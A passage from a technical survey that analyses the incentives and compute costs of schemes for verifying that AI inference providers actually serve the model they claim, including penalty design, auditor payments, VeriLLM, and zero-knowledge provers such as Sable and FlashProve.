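But the two losses do not match. The cheating provider pays only if somebody reviews the answer, whereas the honest provider risks conviction on every answer, including those that nobody reviews. Another part of the same model has a challenger who disputes an honest answer losing its deposit with probability 1 − f, so f must be the chance of a wrong ruling once a dispute has begun. The honest provider's average loss is then qfS, and the condition becomes

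S > saving/(q(d − f)).

The table compares the two conditions for a saving of 0.6 cents.

| q | d | f | Published condition | Corrected condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 1% | 15 cents | 12.1 cents |
| 5% | 99.9% | 5% | no penalty is enough | 12.6 cents |
| 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.001% | $207 | $154 |
| 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.01% | no penalty is enough | $155 |

The published condition requires a larger penalty than necessary, so a service that follows it is still safe against cheap substitution. But the condition wrongly rules out light sampling whenever f exceeds qd. The corrected condition requires only that d exceed f.

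The same model leaves out the share of S that a challenger receives for winning. The challenger receives this share even when the ruling against an honest provider is wrong. With S = $154, a half share and f = 1%, a groundless challenge would bring in 77 cents on average. The challenger's own deposit would have to be about 78 cents to make such challenges unprofitable, even if filing them cost nothing.

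Committee members earn a fixed fee if they clear the provider and a share of the penalty if they convict it, so they have a financial reason to convict if the share is larger than the fee. Yao and colleagues require only that each payment cover the cost of the work, but a designer could make the two payments equal.

### Penalties that shrink

Some services take a percentage of the provider's remaining deposit, rather than a fixed sum, each time the provider cheats. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies three such designs: EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn. Restaking means using a deposit that already secures the Ethereum blockchain to secure another service as well.

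Suppose auditors check 1% of answers with a perfect test and each flag costs the provider 20% of its deposit. If cheating saves 0.6 cents per answer, the simple condition requires a $3 deposit, because 1% of the 60-cent penalty is 0.6 cents. After the first flag, the deposit falls to $2.40 and the next penalty to 48 cents. The expected penalty is then 0.48 cents per answer, less than the 0.6 cents saved, so cheating is profitable.

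Shang and colleagues calculate that removing this incentive requires multiplying the first deposit by 1 + δqb/(1 − δ), where b is the share taken per flag and δ is the chance that the provider remains in the service for another round. With δ = 0.95, q = 1% and b = 20%, the deposit must be 3.8% larger. They estimate that cheating under the three designs would earn a provider 1.5% to 8% more than honest service.

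These figures depend on what counts as a round. Shang and colleagues base δ on the daily rate at which operators leave, but each round in their model contains one decision about whether to cheat and at most one audit. A provider that serves 10,000 answers a day makes 10,000 such decisions. Spreading the daily exit rate over them raises the factor from 1.038 to about 390, so increasing the deposit is no longer a practical remedy.

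A busy provider is also easier to expel. Suppose the service expels any provider whose deposit falls below half its original amount. That takes four flags, or about 400 cheated answers. At one cheated answer a day, expulsion would take more than a year, which is why Shang and colleagues find that expulsion hardly matters. At 10,000 a day, it takes about an hour. By then the provider has saved $2.40 and lost $1.77 of its deposit, a gain of 63 cents, but it loses its future business with the service.

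The simplest remedy is to charge a fixed 60 cents per flag and suspend the provider when its deposit cannot cover the next charge. Shang and colleagues note that taking the whole deposit the first time cheating is detected also solves the problem. For services that want to keep partial penalties, they propose more frequent audits after a bad record, penalties that depend on reputation, and slower release of deposits. In their simulations, these measures reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

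### How Proof of Sampling works

In Proof of Sampling, the network orders and pays for random checks, so it doesn't rely on volunteers to do them. Zhang and Wang designed it for networks that let anyone join, download the model and serve it. For language models, the customer sends a request to a randomly chosen provider, which returns a signed answer and its hash. With probability q, the network then picks a second machine at random, and the customer sends it the same request. The provider does not know in advance whether a check will follow or who will do it.

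If the two hashes match, both machines receive the fee R and the customer gets a discount. If they differ, all the machines in the network vote on which machine was dishonest, and a two-thirds majority decides. The dishonest machine pays S, the honest one still receives R, and the customer gets its fee back plus a third of S.

Let C be the cost of computing an answer honestly. Zhang and Wang assume the worst case, in which a cheating provider spends nothing on computing. They also let the provider control a fraction r of the network, so the second machine is an accomplice with probability r. A cheating provider saves C, and with probability q(1 − r) it loses both the fee and the penalty. Honesty therefore pays better if

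q > C/((1 − r)(R + S)).

In the paper's example, r = 10%, R = 1.2C and S = 150C, which gives q = 0.735%, so checks would add 0.735% to the network's computing. The formula for q is the earlier deterrence condition with C as the saving, 1 − r as the detection rate, and the lost fee R added to the penalty S.

If the provider and its accomplices controlled half the network, the required q would rise only to 1.3%. An outside motive would raise it more, to about 7.6% if the provider also earned 10C from an altered answer.

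### Is honesty the only equilibrium?

Zhang and Wang claim that their protocol has a unique Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and that everyone in it is honest. The proof assumes that two machines never return matching answers unless they are colluding or both are honest. This assumption is too strong for language models.

First, a cheating provider's answer can match an honest one. The chance of a complete match was estimated earlier at 43% for ten-token answers from a 4-bit Llama. At that rate, an audit catches a cheat with probability d = 57%, and the audit rate q must rise from 0.735% to 1.3%. If audits caught only 1.3% of cheats, as in the earlier example, the network would have to audit 57% of all answers.

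Two cheating machines can also produce matching outputs. Proof of Sampling uses reproducible arithmetic and gives both machines the same random seed, so if both run the same popular 4-bit copy of the model, they will return the same text without communicating. Suppose honest computing costs 1 cent, the copy costs 0.4 cents and the fee is 1.2 cents. If both machines use the copy, each earns 0.8 cents. If the second machine runs the real model instead, it exposes the provider but earns only 0.2 cents, because its fee is the same and its costs are higher. The provider has no reason to switch either, as long as it expects the second machine to use the copy. Everyone using the copy is therefore a second equilibrium, and it is more profitable than the honest one.

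The more general form of the protocol can address this by assigning several auditors to each check and dividing their pay among those who prove honest. With two auditors and a pool of 2.4 cents, each nets 0.8 cents if both use the copy. If only one runs the real model, that auditor collects the whole pool and nets 1.4 cents. Giving the auditor part of the penalty would have the same effect.

Disagreements between honest machines also take more computing to settle here than in schemes whose referee needs little computing. If voters in a network of 1,000 machines all rerun the disputed answer, and 1% of honest checks end in a mismatch, the votes would use about ten times as much computing as the checks.

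Zhang and Wang worked at Hyperbolic Labs, one of the five hosts in the later Token-DiFR test. *Proof of Sampling* gives a design and worked examples but reports no audits or penalties in a running service. Hyperbolic's divergence in the Token-DiFR test does not show whether the protocol was in use.

### Why checkers stop checking

When checking is voluntary, as in opML, checkers face the verifier's dilemma. If no provider cheats, a checker spends money on reruns and never collects a penalty, so it stops checking. Once every checker has stopped, providers can cheat without being caught, so cheating returns.

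Zhang and Wang calculate the equilibrium of such a system. If a rerun costs C and a successful challenge brings the checker a net 100C, checking breaks even when the provider cheats on one answer in 101, or about 1%. With the same fee and penalty as before, cheating breaks even when checkers examine one answer in 151, or 0.66%. At equilibrium, providers therefore cheat on about 1% of answers, and almost all of those cheats go unnoticed. A customer who sent 50 requests a day would receive a false answer about every two days.

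Raising the provider's penalty does not reduce cheating unless the checker's reward also rises. With a larger penalty, fewer checks are enough to make cheating unprofitable, so checkers check less often. The cheating share α stays at 1% because it depends only on what checkers spend and earn.

Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no payment rule can produce a stable outcome in which the provider and the auditors are all honest all the time if auditors report only "success" or "fail", an honest answer always passes, and checking costs something. If the provider is always honest, every auditor who checks reports "success". A lazy auditor can submit the same report without checking, so it earns the same pay and avoids the cost of the check.

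Proof of Sampling avoids this result because the second machine must return an answer that it cannot guess. Another solution is for a trusted auditing company to plant false answers. If it plants one in every hundred answers and a recheck costs 0.25 cents, checkers will keep working as long as each false answer they find pays more than 25 cents. With a check that detects only 1.3% of false answers, the reward would have to exceed $19. The planted answers must also look like ordinary ones, or checkers will examine only those.

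Paying more checkers is difficult if anyone can register under several names. Suppose each of k successful checkers receives w(k). To keep a checker from profiting by adding a second name, 2w(k + 1) must be no more than w(k), so the payment per checker must at least halve with each additional checker. If ten checkers are each to receive at least 0.25 cents, a lone checker must receive at least $1.28.

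Shang and colleagues explain that one correct challenger is enough to deter false claims in Arbitrum's dispute game, because a cheater loses its whole deposit. But that challenger has to keep checking during long periods when it finds nothing.

### Paying auditors for agreement

A network without a trusted company may have nobody who knows which auditors' reports are right. Zhao and colleagues therefore use peer prediction, which pays each auditor according to how its report compares with another auditor's. They combine it with planted items, called flags, that a careful auditor will notice.

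For example, suppose 20% of items carry a flag, a check always finds it, and each check costs 1 cent. Two auditors are assigned the same item and can't see each other's reports. If the reports agree, each auditor earns 2 cents, and if they differ, each loses 10. When the other auditor is honest, an honest auditor always agrees with it and makes 1 cent after paying for the check. A lazy auditor that skips the check and always reports "no flag" earns 2 cents on 80% of items and loses 10 on the rest, so it loses 0.4 cents per item on average.

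Zhao and colleagues prove that such payments exist under fairly mild conditions, and linear programming can find them. The payments also work when checks sometimes miss a flag and when the true rate of cheating is small but unknown. With more than two auditors, each auditor's pay is its average score against all the others.

The guarantee holds only if the other auditors are honest. If both auditors in the example always report "no flag" without looking, their reports agree and each earns 2 cents at no cost, twice the honest profit. An auditor that then starts checking loses 10 cents whenever it finds a flag. Zhao and colleagues analyse how many colluding or malicious auditors their payments can withstand, but the method needs enough honest auditors from the start. A company that plants the flags and keeps a list of them can avoid this problem by paying auditors according to the list.

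### A winning challenger can lose money

Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, shows that a cheating party can win back much of its own penalty. The paper studies optimistic rollups, but the problem arises wherever the first successful challenger collects the cheater's deposit. A cheating provider that sees a challenge coming can challenge itself from a second account and make sure this dispute finishes first. It then collects the reward and loses only the part of the deposit that the rules withhold from the winner. Lee notes that most rollups give challengers nearly the whole deposit, while Arbitrum guarantees them only 1%.

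The provider can recover most of the reward without a second account by auctioning the right to win first. Suppose nine challengers have each spent $10 to open a dispute, and the value they place on winning varies by up to $50. In Lee's auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The top two bids are close, so the winner gains only about $5 on average, which does not cover the $10 it spent. The other eight lose their $10, and the provider recovers all but about $10 of the reward.

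Lee's condition for joining the auction includes a challenger's gain from winning but not its risk of losing. With nine equal bidders, each has a one-in-nine chance of winning, so joining is worthwhile only if the spread in values exceeds $900, rather than Lee's $100. This makes it harder to attract newcomers. But challengers who have already paid to open a dispute have nothing more to lose by bidding, so the auction remains a threat when several of them are waiting.

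Lee proposes holding the reward until every dispute over the claim has ended, so that the provider cannot decide who wins by choosing which dispute finishes first. This delay may encourage others to copy early challenges. He also suggests that challengers commit to their challenges in secret and reveal them together, which adds transactions and fees.

Self-challenges also change the deterrence condition, because if a provider can recover a share w of its penalty S, only (1 − w)S counts. At a 5% chance of detection and a saving of 0.6 cents, S must rise from 12 cents to 24 cents if the provider can recover half, and to $12 if it can recover 99%. If it can recover everything, no penalty deters it. A designer who gives challengers a larger share to keep them checking therefore has to raise the total penalty. Under TAO's rules, the challenger and the committee can together receive the entire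 penalty.

### How VeriLLM makes auditors do the work

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) requires auditors to show numbers they could get only by running the model. For each request, a scheduler picks one provider and several auditors from the same pool of machines. The scheduler chooses them with a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number and a proof that the scheduler computed it correctly, so anyone can check that it did not favour particular machines.

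The provider commits to its activations as it generates the answer. Each auditor then runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass and posts a Merkle root over its own activations for the last token. Those activations depend on the whole text, so an auditor cannot produce them by processing only the end. After the auditors have posted their roots, the scheduler sends them the provider's activations, and each auditor commits to a verdict. A new random draw then selects positions in the last token's activations. The auditors open their values at those positions, and a smart contract compares them with the provider's, allowing for small rounding differences.

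The order of these steps prevents an auditor from copying the provider's numbers or preparing only the positions it will have to show. But Wang and colleagues' protocol computes the draw from the posted roots with the scheduler's verifiable random function, while their security analysis uses a public hash of the roots. With a public hash, the last auditor to post could try many false roots until it got a draw that suited it. Lim and Yong found the same weakness in draws derived from a commitment. If the draw came from the scheduler's function, the auditor would need the scheduler's help to do this.

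Every machine both serves and checks, using the same software interface and message formats. This increases the number of possible auditors and makes a check look like an ordinary request, so an operator cannot tell when it is safe to skip the work. The two look alike only while the machine reads the text. After that, a provider is asked for one token after another, and an auditor is not. The auditor has done its work by then, but a provider can tell that it is serving and could switch to a model that needs less compute.

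Auditors deter the provider by checking every answer. With q = 100% and the 99.85% detection rate that Wang and colleagues report, a penalty just above what the provider saves by cheating would be enough, provided that most auditors are honest.

### Auditors' pay and the cost of VeriLLM

Wang and colleagues give an example pay rule in arbitrary units. If the auditors accept the answer, the provider and each auditor in the majority earn 6, and auditors who disagree lose 2. If the auditors reject it, each auditor in the majority still earns 6, and the provider loses 2. The provider can dispute the rejection once by paying 8, and a larger group of auditors then decides. If the provider wins, it gets the 8 back and earns 6. If it loses, it loses 10 in total.

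Disputing is therefore worthwhile if the provider has more than an even chance of winning. An honest provider should have that chance and a cheating provider should not, as long as most auditors in the whole network are honest. If the first group happens to have a dishonest majority, its rejection is not final. However, the second group may have to be large. For a 99% chance of a correct decision, Wang and colleagues' formula gives 26 auditors if 80% of the network is honest and 231 if only 60% is.

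The chosen thresholds flagged 1.9% of honest runs, so false alarms would be common. If three auditors erred independently at that rate, a majority would wrongly reject about 1,100 of every million honest answers. If the errors had a shared cause, such as an unusual GPU on the provider's side, all three auditors would err together and the number could approach 19,000.

The figures for VeriLLM's overhead vary. Wang and colleagues put verification at about 1% of the cost of inference, and at 0.78% of inference time in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. But their breakdown of that test lists 33 milliseconds for the auditors' pass and 15 for the blockchain steps, which together make up 3.5% of the total time. The auditors' pass alone takes 2.6% as long as inference, so three auditors would use at least 7.7% as much GPU time as the provider.

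That is still much less than the quarter of generation compute implied by Karvonen and colleagues' measurements. The provider in this test produced only about 100 tokens per second, which suggests it was not serving many customers at once. A busy host generates more efficiently, so checking would take more compute relative to generation.

Computing is also only part of what customers would pay for. Under the example rule, each of three auditors earns as much as the provider, so three-quarters of the payments would go to checking. The blockchain fees on the Optimism rollup come to about 0.32 cents per answer, more than half of the 0.6 cents that a cheating provider would save in the earlier example. A million answers a day would cost roughly $3,200 in fees.

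## What it costs to prove every query, and to check a sample instead

A customer who does not want to rely on VeriLLM's auditors can ask for a zero-knowledge proof with every answer, but producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

### Why a proof takes longer than the answer

Proofs work with whole numbers, so the provider first converts the model to them. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.37 becomes 37 and an activation of 0.52 becomes 52. Their product is 1,924, which the model divides by 100 and rounds down to 19. The prover, the program that builds the proof, has to justify both steps: 37 × 52 = 1,924, and 1,924 = 19 × 100 + 24. With the second equation alone, the provider could falsely claim 18, because 1,924 = 18 × 100 + 124 is also true. The prover must therefore also show that the remainder is between 0 and 99, by checking that 24 appears in a table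 of allowed values. The equations are called constraints and the table checks are called lookups. Lookups also handle functions such as softmax, which are awkward to write as equations.

The arithmetic also wraps around at a prime number, as a clock does at twelve. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 equals 1, so a provider could pass off 1 as the product unless the proof shows that the true result is too small to wrap. The prover in *Sable* uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and a single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of that, so every such sum needs a guaranteed limit on its size.

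The prover then commits to the intermediate values and proves that they satisfy all the constraints. Many constraints are sums of products, which a method called sumcheck handles in rounds. In each round, the verifier supplies a random number and the prover makes one pass over the remaining terms, which halves their number. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The verifier's work grows with the number of rounds and the prover's with the number of terms, so checking takes much less computation than proving. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, the proof in *Sable* contains 108 billion lookups, or about 26 million per token.

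Ordinary AI hardware is poorly suited to generating proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The intermediate values may also exceed the GPU's memory, in which case the prover has to move them elsewhere and reload them, or compute them again.

In return, the customer can be nearly certain that each answer came from the committed model. In *Sable*, a false proof passes with probability about one in 10³¹, assuming the hash function behaves ideally. The customer needs no auditor, no sample and no tolerance for rounding. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the weights.

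### Proving times since zkLLM

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a pass of Llama-2-13B over 2,048 tokens, with a proof of under 200 kB. The 388 seconds in the comparison by Anchuri and colleagues was for the smaller Llama-2-7B. Later provers are much faster. The table converts the published figures to seconds of proving per 1,000 tokens.

| Prover | Model | Text proved | Hardware | Seconds per 1,000 tokens |
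|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 tokens | one A100 GPU | 392 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (0.12 billion weights) | probably 32 tokens | CPU server | about 680 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | whole answer | CPU server | 345 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (0.27 billion weights) | whole answer | CPU server | 698 |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 tokens | CPU server | about 300 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | not stated | one H100 GPU | 19 |
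| *Sable* | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 23 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token) | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | one H100 GPU | 9 |

The figures for zkGPT, DeepProve, zkAgent and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues, who warn that published results are not directly comparable because the systems use different hardware, security levels and number formats. They inferred the 32 tokens for zkGPT from the size of its matrices. Qu, Sun and colleagues designed *zkGPT* to hide the weights, as zkLLM does, but their prover handles much smaller models. DeepProve and zkAgent prove a whole generated answer at once instead of proving the growing text again for each new token.

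Attestable's figure comes from the start-up's own blog. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls its benchmarks alpha results, limits the text to 16,000 tokens and converts the matrix multiplications to integers. The table leaves out *NanoZK* (2026), whose figure of about two minutes for GPT-2 is a projection. Its measurements for a full block of layers stop at a width of 128 activations per token, while GPT-2 has 768.

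Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as serving the same model with vLLM, and 94 times as long at the heaviest load.

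These multiples depend on what the proof is compared with. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, FlashProve's baseline is prompt processing, which takes less compute per token than generating an answer. *Sable* reports a multiple of 41 to 50, measured on texts in which the model generated only the last 16 tokens. Sable's proving speed implies that a proof for a 4,096-token prompt and a 512-token answer would take about 104 seconds. A GPU that handles one such request at a time spends about 20 seconds on it, so the proof takes about five times as long. A GPU that handles 32 at once, which is closer to how commercial hosts work, spends 2.4 seconds per request, so the multiple rises to 43.

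### What a proof covers

In its main benchmark, FlashProve checks one token per request, proving that the integer model ranks it first after the preceding text. Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to speed. But *Sable*, which describes a rival system, points out that this optional check of every token uses a looser rule than picking the top token, that FlashProve does not check sampling, and that a reply cut short still passes. The proofs in *Sable* cover every generated token, where the reply stops, and sampling from a fixed seed.

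However, these proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights. A host that attached a proof to each of a million daily answers would reveal its weights in about half an hour, so these proofs suit open models.

All the provers in the table work on an integer version of the model, which behaves differently from the original, so the customer would get a certified answer from a slightly worse model. In *Sable*, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia texts. It scored 81.8% on the MMLU exam, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit model, and 88.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 88.6%. An ordinary 8-bit copy lost at most 0.2 points on either test.

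A host cannot avoid this by serving the ordinary model and proving the integer one afterwards. FlashProve's integer model disagreed with the 16-bit model at 7% to 9% of positions. At 8%, a 50-token reply would match completely less than 2% of the time. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies generated in the usual way matched the integer model's top choice at every token.

Song proposes to prove ordinary 16-bit and 8-bit serving instead. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion weights, about five times what *Sable* reports for a model fifty times larger. The paper has one author and is a few weeks old, so others may improve on the work or find faults in it.

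### One formula for the cost

Proofs, samples and disputes fit the same formula. If generating one answer costs 1, the extra cost per answer is

q × (cost of a check) + (cost added to every answer) + (share of answers disputed) × (cost of a dispute).

Proving every answer sets q, the share of answers checked, to 100%, and each proof takes at least 40 times as much compute as generating the answer. A recheck takes about a quarter of the compute needed to generate an answer, so rechecking 0.3% of answers adds 0.075% to the compute used for inference.

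The second term is easy to overlook. Saving TOPLOC's fingerprints slowed Prime Intellect's contributors by about 1%, thirteen times the overhead of those rechecks. The second term also includes the overhead of serving an integer model so that the provider can prove some answers later. In the test with 32 simultaneous requests, the integer model in *Sable* used 72% more GPU time per answer than an 8-bit floating-point copy, though slightly less than the 16-bit original.

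The third term is small when a referee recomputes one operator, as in Verde, or when a dispute takes about one extra run, as in TAO. It is large in Proof of Sampling if the whole network votes. In the earlier example with 1,000 machines, the checks add 0.7% and the votes add 7%.

### A million queries a day

Suppose a host serves a million queries a day. At 388 seconds per proof, proving every answer would take 388 million seconds a day, or about 4,500 provers running continuously. Proving a sample of 3,000 answers would take about 14 provers. Recomputing those 3,000 answers instead would add at most 0.3% to the host's serving compute, assuming a recheck takes no more compute than generating the answer.

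With the newer provers, the numbers are smaller but still large:

- FlashProve needs about 9.3 seconds for each 1,024-token request, so it would need about 108 H100 GPUs to prove a million of them a day. Customers would download nearly 19 TB of proofs.
- At the speed reported in *Sable*, proving a million 4,096-token texts would take about 1,070 GPUs, compared with 22 to serve them. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour the paper assumes, a proof costs 6.4 cents and the daily bill would be $64,000. Putting four texts in each proof lowers this to $44,000, because the texts share the work on the weights.

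Proving only 3,000 of the million texts would take about three GPUs and cost $192 a day. That is still about 15% of the cost of serving them all, because each proof costs 50 times as much as the answer.

### When IMMACULATE's proving cost is negligible

Guo and colleagues call the overhead of their proofs negligible, assuming that the auditor picks fewer than one request in 100,000. At 3,000 audits a day, that means more than 300 million requests a day. Each proof takes at least 400 times as long as the answer, so 3,000 proofs take at least as long as 1.2 million answers. That is 0.4% of the time needed to answer 300 million queries. A host with only a million queries a day would spend 120% as long proving its sample as answering all its customers. For the mixture-of-experts models, whose proofs take 800 to 900 times as long as the answer, the figure at a million queries is 240% to 270%.

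The proofs run on an ordinary processor while the answers come from a pair of GPUs, so an hour of proving and an hour of serving have different costs. If an hour on the processor cost a tenth as much as an hour on the two GPUs, the 120% would fall to 12% of the serving bill. But when a GPU generates dozens of answers at once, each one costs less than its running time suggests. If Guo and colleagues timed answers one by one, the multiple for a busy host would be higher.

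A provider might reduce its costs by using a few GPU enclaves only for audits. Enclaves run slower and are available on only some chips, but this matters little for 3,000 answers a day. If the full-precision run took three times as long as the original answer, the audits would add 0.9% to compute time. Guo and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### Fewer checks or cheaper checks

Comparing schemes at 3,000 audits each is misleading, because a check that detects more cheats needs fewer of them. A 95% chance of detection costs about 3/(αd) times as much as one check. Suppose a provider cheats on 1% of its answers (α = 1%):

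- A proof of an integer model detects any departure, so d is almost 1 and 300 proofs are enough. At 50 times the cost of an answer, they cost as much as 15,000 answers, or 1.5% of a day's traffic. This leaves out the cost of serving the integer model.
- For 300-token answers from a 4-bit copy, Token-DiFR needs about 1,800 rechecks, which already allows for false alarms. At a quarter of an answer each, they cost as much as 450 answers, or 0.045%.
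- For answers from an 8-bit copy, IMMACULATE needs about 23,000 audits at its lowest measured detection rate. At 400 times the answer's running time, they take as long as 9.2 million answers, or about nine days of traffic.

An 8-bit copy is harder to detect than a 4-bit one, so the last two figures describe different cheats. Even so, an auditor with the weights has little reason to ask for proofs. If the weights are secret, an exact proof can take far less work than a weak check repeated thousands of times. However, the 300 proofs must come from a prover that hides the weights, because 300 non-hiding proofs a day would reveal the model in about two months.

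### The schemes side by side

The table assumes a million answers a day of about 500 tokens each, with 3,000 audits for the sampling schemes. The figures for the two provers are instead for the texts they were tested on. "Extra compute" is relative to the compute needed to serve the answers once.

| Scheme | Extra compute | Storage or data sent | Delay before an answer is final | What the customer is assured of |
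|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve on every answer | 72–94 times prompt processing | 19 MB per answer | about 4 minutes for a batch, plus 17 seconds to check | The checked token fits the committed integer model, and the weights stay hidden |
| *Sable* on every answer | 41–50 times | 141 MB per answer | 92 seconds, plus 19 to check | Every token follows from the committed integer model |
| Rechecking with TOPLOC or Token-DiFR | under 0.1%, plus about 1% for TOPLOC's fingerprints | 4 GB of fingerprints a day for TOPLOC; prompts and seeds for Token-DiFR | none | Frequent cheating is likely to show up |
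| IMMACULATE | up to 1% of GPU throughput, plus CPU time equal to 1.2–2.7 million answers | 500 GB a day | none | Frequent cheating is likely to show up, if the enclave is sound |
| Random-path test | about 45 milliseconds of commitment per answer | 800 TB a day, unless the auditor challenges at once | none | A different model is likely to show up, but one altered value is not |
| Verde with two providers | 150–300% | hashes, with the input sent to both providers | until the second provider finishes | The answer is right if one provider is honest |
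| opML | one full rerun per checker | input and model available to all checkers | the challenge window | The answer is right if an honest checker reran it |
| TAO | 0.3%, plus one rerun for each answer checked | hashes, with the input kept for challengers | the challenge window | The answer is within the tolerance if a challenger reran it and most of the committee is honest |
| VeriLLM with three auditors | 8–75% | activations until the random draw | about 0.05 seconds in the published test | The answer is right if most auditors are honest |

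"None" in the delay column means the customer can use the answer at once. The random-path test has the lightest checks, but the host must compute commitments for every answer. At 45 milliseconds each, a million answers take about half a day of GPU time.

A proof that takes 92 seconds arrives after the customer has read the answer. A provider that serves an integer model could also make proofs only on request. It would commit to each answer, keep the tokens and the seed, and rerun the model when a customer asks for a proof, since an integer model gives the same result every time. If customers asked about one answer in a thousand, proofs at 50 times the cost of an answer would add 5% to the serving bill. Customers could then verify a suspicious answer without an auditor, a committee or a second provider, if they asked before the provider deleted its records.
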